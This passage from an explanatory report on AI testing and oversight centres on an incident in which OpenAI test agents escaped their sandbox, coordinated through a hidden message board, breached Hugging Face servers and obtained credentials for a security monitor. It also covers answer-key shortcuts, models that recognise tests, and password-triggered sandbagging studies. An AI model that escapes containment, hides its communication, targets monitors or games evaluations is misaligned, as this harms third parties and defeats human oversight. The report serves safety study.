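| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The June decision looks the worst in retrospect, because the responders already knew that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

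In July the company treated the compromise as a fault to repair. It closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another and were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

The tests also resumed on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the experiments OpenAI began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

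Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed accounts on a few other services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

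The delay on 19 July allowed further damage. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

OpenAI seems too reassuring when it calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own review found that the research model's probing of its environment and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems in tests before release.

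The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had also raised security concerns with top executives months before the incident. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is evidence that the agents' reasoning contained visible signs of trouble early enough for someone to act on them.

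OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these types of behaviour. Testing the monitor on the same incident therefore gives weaker evidence about how well the system would detect the next one.

Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor that doesn't recognise messages in an odd place as communication will miss them in all 50 agents, so its flags are not independent. Hindsight helps most in recognising that kind of thing. If the flags were independent, even a monitor that flagged just one in 20 such agents would probably have raised an alarm, because its chance of missing all 50 would be 0.95^50, or about 8%.

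Catching one incident also doesn't tell us how often a monitor gives false alarms. If it wrongly flags one agent in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents will produce about 30 false alarms, and tired staff may dismiss a real alarm among them. A fairer trial would mix ordinary runs with incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied.

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert, investigated and reached a largely correct diagnosis, but the run continued.

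### TGN1412 and the first human dose

Drug developers face a similar decision when they first give a new compound to a person. In March 2006, a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that strongly activates the immune system's T cells, went badly wrong.

The developers based the starting dose on animal tests. *TGN1412* reports that monkeys received 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks without apparent harm. The drug targets a receptor found on the T cells of both monkeys and humans, so the developers thought the monkey result was relevant. After applying safety margins, they gave the first volunteers 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkey dose. All six men who received it had a cytokine storm, a violent immune reaction, and became critically ill, but they survived after intensive care.

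The dose would have harmed the first man however far apart the infusions were, but it harmed five more because staff gave them so close together. Eight men, two of whom received a placebo, were infused at intervals of about ten minutes. Symptoms began roughly an hour after each infusion of the drug. At that pace, staff can start seven infusions in an hour, the first at minute zero and the seventh at minute 60. If they need another ten minutes to recognise that something is wrong, they will have started all eight. If they had waited a day after the first volunteer, the drug would have harmed only one man.

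The trial led to the first European guideline on reducing risk in first-in-human trials, issued in 2007. Regulators revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, and the new version took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Nobody had given the French compound to humans before. Several trials had studied other drugs that block the same enzyme, but that experience did not guarantee that the new compound was safe. Similarly, a developer testing a new version of a familiar model should not assume it is safe because of experience with earlier versions.

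Starting doses changed as well. *Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15* explains that American and European guidance now recommends starting highly active immune drugs at the minimum anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in a human. Researchers estimate this dose largely from experiments on human cells. The older method starts from the highest dose that did no visible harm in animals and works down. *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends using the newer method alongside animal data, and warns that the newer method may give a conservative starting dose.

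The newer method of setting a starting dose doesn't always give the lower figure. In *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, researchers used it to calculate 4.9 nanograms per kilogram from the expected effect on cells, but calculated 3.2 from the animal result, and chose a starting dose of 3. Using both methods protected them against an error in either.

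Guidance also calls for staggered dosing, in which one or two people receive the drug and staff wait before treating anyone else. *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of the eNAMPT-Neutralizing ALT-100 Mab in Healthy Volunteers* describes a trial with four groups of eight, each split between drug and placebo in the same proportion as the TGN1412 volunteers. The groups received rising doses, from 0.1 to 4 mg/kg, and at every dose the staff treated two people first and waited before treating the other six.

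In AI testing, a sandbox that held an earlier model is like the monkey result. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out. The comparison is imperfect because an AI test has no single dose to turn down, and agents, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, can pass one another instructions that make the problem worse. Volunteers also agree to take a risk, which Hugging Face had not done, and that is a reason for AI testers to be more careful than drug companies.

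### A procedure for first tests

Both cases support a similar procedure. This version is for a laboratory testing an agent's hacking ability, but most of it applies to any test of a possibly dangerous system.

1. Limit the first exposure. The testers should start with the weakest set-up that could show anything at all: a short run, few tools, no real credentials and no service that other copies also use. That is roughly the logic of the minimum-effect dose. They shouldn't choose the set-up only because the last model did no harm in it.

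2. Test one copy before many. Suppose a laboratory plans to run 30,000 agents, and 1,200 of them, or 4%, would misbehave. A single agent has only a 4% chance of revealing this. A batch of 50 has an 87% chance, and a batch of 100 has a 98% chance. One copy is enough to catch a failure that happens nearly every time, as with TGN1412, but the next step should be about 100 copies rather than 30,000. The wait between steps has to be longer than the time a problem takes to appear and staff take to notice it.

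The small batches should include the conditions most likely to cause trouble. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A first batch of easy tasks could have given false reassurance. Some problems also arise only when many agents run together, since a lone agent has no others to talk to on a message board. Each increase in the number of agents is therefore a first test under new conditions, and it needs close attention even if the previous step went well.

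3. Set stop conditions in advance, and name who can stop the test. For an isolated test, three good conditions are any contact with the internet, any message between agents that should be working alone, and any account that staff did not create. The signals in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July each met at least one of these. The engineer on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, and continuing after a stop condition should require a more senior person's approval.

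False alarms will waste some time, but the break-even rule suggests that staff should tolerate many of them. If a day's pause costs $1m, a breach would cost $100m and pausing would prevent 80% of that loss, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 1.25%. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This rightly puts the burden on staff to justify continuing, but whether it would have stopped the June run depends on how severe the system rated the alert.

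4. Monitor tests at least as closely as releases. With the filters off, monitoring has to do more of the work. OpenAI now requires it for every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents must also be unable to reach the monitor. In July they obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's.

5. Require a fresh decision to restart. Closing the hole that an agent used is not enough, because the agent may look for another. Whoever approves the restart should see every earlier signal, including those that other teams collected, and should have an explanation of why the agents were looking for a way out. Someone who had seen both the late May observations and the findings of 5 July would have had good reason to doubt that a repair would be sufficient. The test should then start small again, as though it were new.

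OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the breach, it at first saw the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Security staff can repair a server without investigating that cause. OpenAI now decides separately for each type of work whether it can resume, and under what restrictions.

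### The cost in time and accuracy

Going from one agent to 10,000 in tenfold steps takes five runs. Waiting a day after each of the first four adds about four days, plus the time to review the results. In response to the incident and to early evidence about a forthcoming model's hacking ability, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Four days is short by comparison, but the delay is certain and the breach might never happen, so an executive with a release date to meet may consider only the delay.

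The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is good for customers, but a tester who used the same set-up would have seen almost none of this behaviour. OpenAI's production filters would also have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. Short runs can also hide behaviour, because the research model was more likely to find and use the message board the more reasoning it did.

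The early tests are run under tight limits, so their results are best read as a minimum of what the model can do. If the model can do something dangerous with its filters on and an hour to work, the testers may not need to go further. If it can't, they have to relax the limits to learn more. They can turn off the filters first, while keeping the isolation and monitoring, and then lengthen the runs and add tools one at a time. If a task needs the internet, they can build a closed copy of the relevant sites, although it will be less varied than the real internet. Some abilities may remain too dangerous to measure fully, in which case the developer will have to choose its safeguards without a good measurement.

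Weak oversight can also spoil the measurement. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. Many kept working on the tasks only because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check their method. The program would have accepted the answers, and OpenAI could have credited the models with skills they had not shown. Testers who monitored the agents' reasoning could have discarded any runs that used the shortcut.

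## Reading test results and stating what remains unknown

Suppose the testers discard the spoiled runs and find no harmful action in the remaining 300. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would still get through 300 cleanly about 74% of the time, so the testers can't conclude that the agent never fails. They can calculate the failure rate above which 300 clean runs would be surprising.

### The rule of three

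If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided *n* is above 30.

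With 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000, the failure rate of the more dangerous refund agent in the first example, takes 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. Testers should also divide the bound by their check's recall. If the check detects only 80% of harmful actions, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.25%.

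The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one to be conservative can give bad results in later calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose the new agent has had 300 clean runs and would replace a program that fails 0.5% of the time. The bound of 1% makes the agent look twice as bad as the program, but someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely should now expect the agent to fail about 1/302 of the time, or 0.33%. A company that compared the bound with the old program's record would probably keep the worse system.

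### When the bound fails

Engineers studied the limits of failure-free testing long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They showed that if a program has run for some number of hours without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give only even odds that it will run as long again. Even odds of another billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

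That result holds when the test conditions match real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody could convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers write in languages that the testers never tried. After 300 clean runs in English, the failure rate has an upper bound of 1% for the other 90% of customers, but it could be as high as 100% for the 10%. The bound on the overall rate is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Even millions more tests in English could not bring it below 10%.

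The bound also fails if the runs are not independent. If the 300 cases are 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and the agent treats all ten versions alike, the testers have only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. Usually the results for different versions are only partly correlated. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases count as about 55 independent trials, so the bound is about 5.5%.

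Safeguards can also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe systems that run several programs, written by separate teams, to do the same job. An input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make the others fail. By the same reasoning, if a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 will get past both only if the attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than average to get past the monitor. That seems unlikely if both are language models with similar training.

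If testers find a failure and the developer fixes it, the fix may introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the fix are weak evidence about the new version.

Computers now make very long tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that other doubts then become more important, such as whether testers can trust the program that runs the tests and the one that judges the results. If there is a 5% chance that the judging program would have passed anything, no number of clean runs will reduce that chance. The testers have to give the program known failures and see whether it catches them.

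### From a capability score to a risk

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks can clearly hack, but the score is not a probability of harm. Estimating the risk also requires assumptions about who will try to misuse the model, whether they will have access to it, how well its safeguards will hold, how much its help will add to what they could already do, and how severe the damage would be. The figures below are invented.

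| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt a serious attack in a year | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of them with access to this model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those who get past its safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Extra chance of success with its help | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Loss from each successful attack | $1m | $5m | $20m |
| **Expected extra loss per year** | **$250** | **$0.6m** | **$600m** |

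The last row is the product of the others. Its range is too wide, because the five assumptions are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each pair of low and high figures is a 90% range, and the errors are unrelated to each other, a 90% range for the total is roughly $13,000 to $11m, with the top still about 850 times the bottom.

The 60% score affects only the fourth row, and only loosely. A developer who wants to narrow the total range may do better to work on the third row, which has the widest range. If red-teaming showed that between 5% and 20% of attackers get past the safeguards, the top of the total range would be about 290 times the bottom. The red-teaming result would no longer apply if someone stole the weights.

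### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure the fourth row directly by giving some people a model and others none. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

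Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

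This result doesn't prove that the models didn't help, because the interval includes a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its power. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

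Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a model that pools all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned main result would have had with more successes.

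For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the 6.6% is exact, that means about 2 extra percentage points of success, with an interval from 2 points fewer to 9 points more. An overseer could put those figures in the fourth row of a table like the one above. They are good evidence against a tenfold effect on novices in these conditions, but poor evidence against a doubling.

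The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it didn't measure whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone. It also didn't measure what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

The best models had already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge. But in the laboratory, participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the models often produced wrong sequences for the DNA task. High benchmark scores therefore poorly predicted how much a novice would gain. The gap between scores and novices' gains may shrink as people get better at using models, so it would be unwise to discount every future score by the same amount.

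Trials like this also take a long time. Newer models came out before the sessions ended, and participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The paper is dated February 2026, six months after the last session, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were out by then. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its frontier safety policy, it gave this delay as one reason its biology evidence remained in a "zone of ambiguity".

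To judge whether an old trial's result applies to a new model, evaluators can run the same quick tests on the old and new models. If the scores are close, the result probably still applies. If the new model scores far higher, the upper end of the trial's interval no longer applies. However, Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, and a test that both models pass can't show how much stronger the newer one is.

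### Too little effort in testing

The shortcut in ExploitGym could have made OpenAI's models look more capable than they were. Errors that make a model look less capable than it is are more dangerous for an overseer, because they lead to too little oversight. The simplest such error is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out a model's full ability.

One cause is a small token budget. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and testers usually limit how many it may use on each task. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers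 expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased the average score by 11.9 points. But larger budgets added only 0.3 points on a software benchmark and 0.3 on a medical one, so testers can't apply the same correction to every benchmark.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model was much better at hacking when it had more tokens. It had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about four hours when given 50 million. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks, and applying the rule of three to those results would have given a reassuring upper bound on the success rate.

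Newer models also gain more from larger token budgets, so a tester who keeps the old budget will underestimate how fast models are improving. Testers can avoid this by testing at several budgets and plotting the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores of all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

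### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a request looked like an exam question.

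A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to 35 openly available models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and with 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the reply. Compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the introduction said that the situation was real, so good behaviour for an examiner does not fully explain the drop. Some models complied more often with a changed introduction, including one whose compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the request was hypothetical. Wording clearly affects the results, but there is no single "test effect" that a tester could subtract.

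The possible error is still large. Suppose a model does something harmful in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and 1% when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.109%. If it also mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.95%, nearly nine times the measured rate.

Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals whether it recognized a test. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, far less often than it could identify a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learned about tests in training may make it act more safely even when its reasoning never mentions being tested. Testers can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary work.

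### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers would notice. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, as a distraction. The other team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

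The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is no better than guessing. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so it was a poor way of telling them apart.

For setting oversight, the score restored by training matters more than a diagnosis of sandbagging. Testers who can train the model should train it on a few correct answers and then use the higher score. This may work less well on a model that has its own reasons to hold back, since Taylor and colleagues tested models that held back depending on a password, and all of them came from the same base model. The method also requires correct answers, which may be unavailable for a task that no person or model has completed. The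 experiment is not evidence that released models sandbag, because the researchers trained these models to do it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer that expects billions of requests can't run enough ordinary tests to bound the rate of very rare failures. Several methods get more information from each test.

A prompt that doesn't produce a harmful answer on one try may produce one on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They assume it will shrink by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000.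 The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for that kind of forecast, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method relies on the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample, so an unlucky sample can distort the forecast. They also tested it only on prompts from the same source as the sample, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails.

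Another approach is to make the rare answers common and then correct the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original, a tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, 60 times the true rate. However, the estimate will tend to miss any kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

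Testers without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the final prompts produce the failure, its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. However, they generate their prompts from random numbers, and warn that the results are not estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

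Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tackled that problem by taking real users' conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. For GPT-5.4, they settled on their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, when a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

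Williams and colleagues were less successful at predicting the rates themselves. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. The forecasts did beat that assumption on most of the rates that changed substantially, which are the ones an overseer most needs to know about. The largest miss was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real product.

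Replaying conversations can't reveal much about extremely rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also reveal little about a new ability, because few people will have asked the old model for something it couldn't do.

### How to report a result

A test report should give whoever sets the level of oversight a point estimate, a range, the assumptions behind them, the conditions nobody tested, and the finding that would change the decision. The payments company from the earlier example could report that its agent has made 3,000 changes in a copy of the payment system and that reviewers found no harmful ones.

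| Part of the report | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.04% of changes are harmful, which gives a 0.4% chance of a $500m loss per quarter under light oversight |
| Range | Up to 0.125% of changes, and from almost zero to a 5% chance of the loss |
| Assumptions | Reviewers spot 80% of harmful changes (they found 40 of 50 planted faults); the agent makes 2,000 changes a quarter; a harmful change has a 0.5% chance of causing the loss, and at most 2% |
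| Untested conditions | Urgent fixes, requests from an attacker, several agents working together, any later version of the model |
| Finding that would change the level | Relax if the top of the range falls below 0.5%; keep intensive oversight if a harmful change appears in further tests |

The 0.125% comes from the rule of three, corrected for recall, which gives 3/(3,000 × 0.8). At 2,000 changes a quarter, that is 2.5 harmful changes, and multiplying by 2% gives the 5%. The point estimate of 0.4% is just below the break-even probability of 0.5%, so a report that gave only that figure would seem to support light oversight, but the range supports keeping the engineers for now.

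The company can also use the report to decide what to work on. To bring the top of the range down to 0.5% by testing alone, it would need about 30,000 clean changes in total. It could get the same result without more tests by capping transfers, if the cap lowered the highest plausible chance of the loss from 2% to 0.2%. If the company prefers to keep testing, it should decide in advance when it will look at the results, because the 95% figure no longer holds if it checks after every batch and stops at the first good result.

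## Writing capability triggers for stricter oversight

A developer can also decide in advance which test results would make it tighten its oversight. A capability trigger is a level of ability at which stricter safeguards or oversight must apply. Developers publish their triggers in frontier safety policies, their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

A capability trigger lets a developer choose a level of protection without estimating the probability of harm. Someone has to judge in advance what protection a model with a certain ability would need, and testers then have to find out whether a model has that ability. The first judgment is easier to make honestly before a model is finished, because once it is awaiting release, everyone who worked on it has a reason to interpret an ambiguous score generously.

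### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts: the ability of concern, a test used as a proxy for it, a safety buffer, a testing interval, a required response, and a rule for what happens if the response isn't ready.

An ability that triggers stricter oversight has to be serious enough to justify it and specific enough to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking an ability closely. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that people could not cause it with tools like those of 2021. And it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

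The choice of baseline year can decide whether a trigger ever takes effect. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon by 2 percentage points over the previous model. No single increase looks alarming, but with the tenth model the chance is 20 points higher than before the first. OpenAI's main biological trigger uses a fixed 2021 baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

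Testers can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so they need an indirect measure. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that signals that the model may have reached the capability level. OpenAI can then check the result with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

Many of these tests work in only one direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on a test of this kind. If a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, that was enough to rule out that it could automate AI research. Once a model can do those tasks, the test can't rule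 anything out, and the testers need a harder one.

Some abilities also undermine the tests for them. OpenAI describes its three tiers for loss of control as exploratory. In the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. In the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. A model with either ability could get a reassuring score. Testers therefore have to look for an earlier sign, such as the ability to hide a flaw in a program from an expert reviewer when asked to.

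The safety buffer is a margin below the trigger, and the developer starts to act when a model's capabilities enter it. The testing interval limits how much a model can change between tests. If either is badly chosen, the other is of little use.

The response to a trigger should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it is in place. OpenAI's framework has two levels of trigger, High and Critical. For High biological ability, it requires security and misuse safeguards that meet a set standard. For Critical ability, OpenAI says only that it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out this gap.

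OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described the update as future work, so it had to design much of its response while it already had the model.

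If the response isn't ready, the developer can stop, use temporary measures or carry on. OpenAI's rule for High is not to release the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed temporary measures if they promptly reduced the risk to an acceptable level. With temporary measures, the developer avoids an all-or-nothing choice but has to judge under pressure whether the measures are good enough.

Some policies also have an exception for competition. Under OpenAI's policy, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. So an outsider can't tell from the trigger alone what OpenAI will do when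 a model reaches it.

### The triggers now in force

OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical covers those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For hacking, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a high-level goal.

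A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High hacking ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

That boundary came too late for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, calls Astra the first model the company has designated Critical and says that Astra wasn't involved, so the models behind the breach were below that designation. A developer that follows this design should isolate and monitor hacking tests well before its models reach the level at which it would restrict development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release.

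Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds meant to give notice before a model reaches that level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses the model against a second set of levels, abbreviated TCL. These appear to be the tiers that, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google tracks below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower tier partly serves as a buffer, with the advantage that testers can look for a lesser ability instead of estimating how far the model is from a greater one that no model has yet shown.

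Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4, from July, as current. That version has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- It can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.
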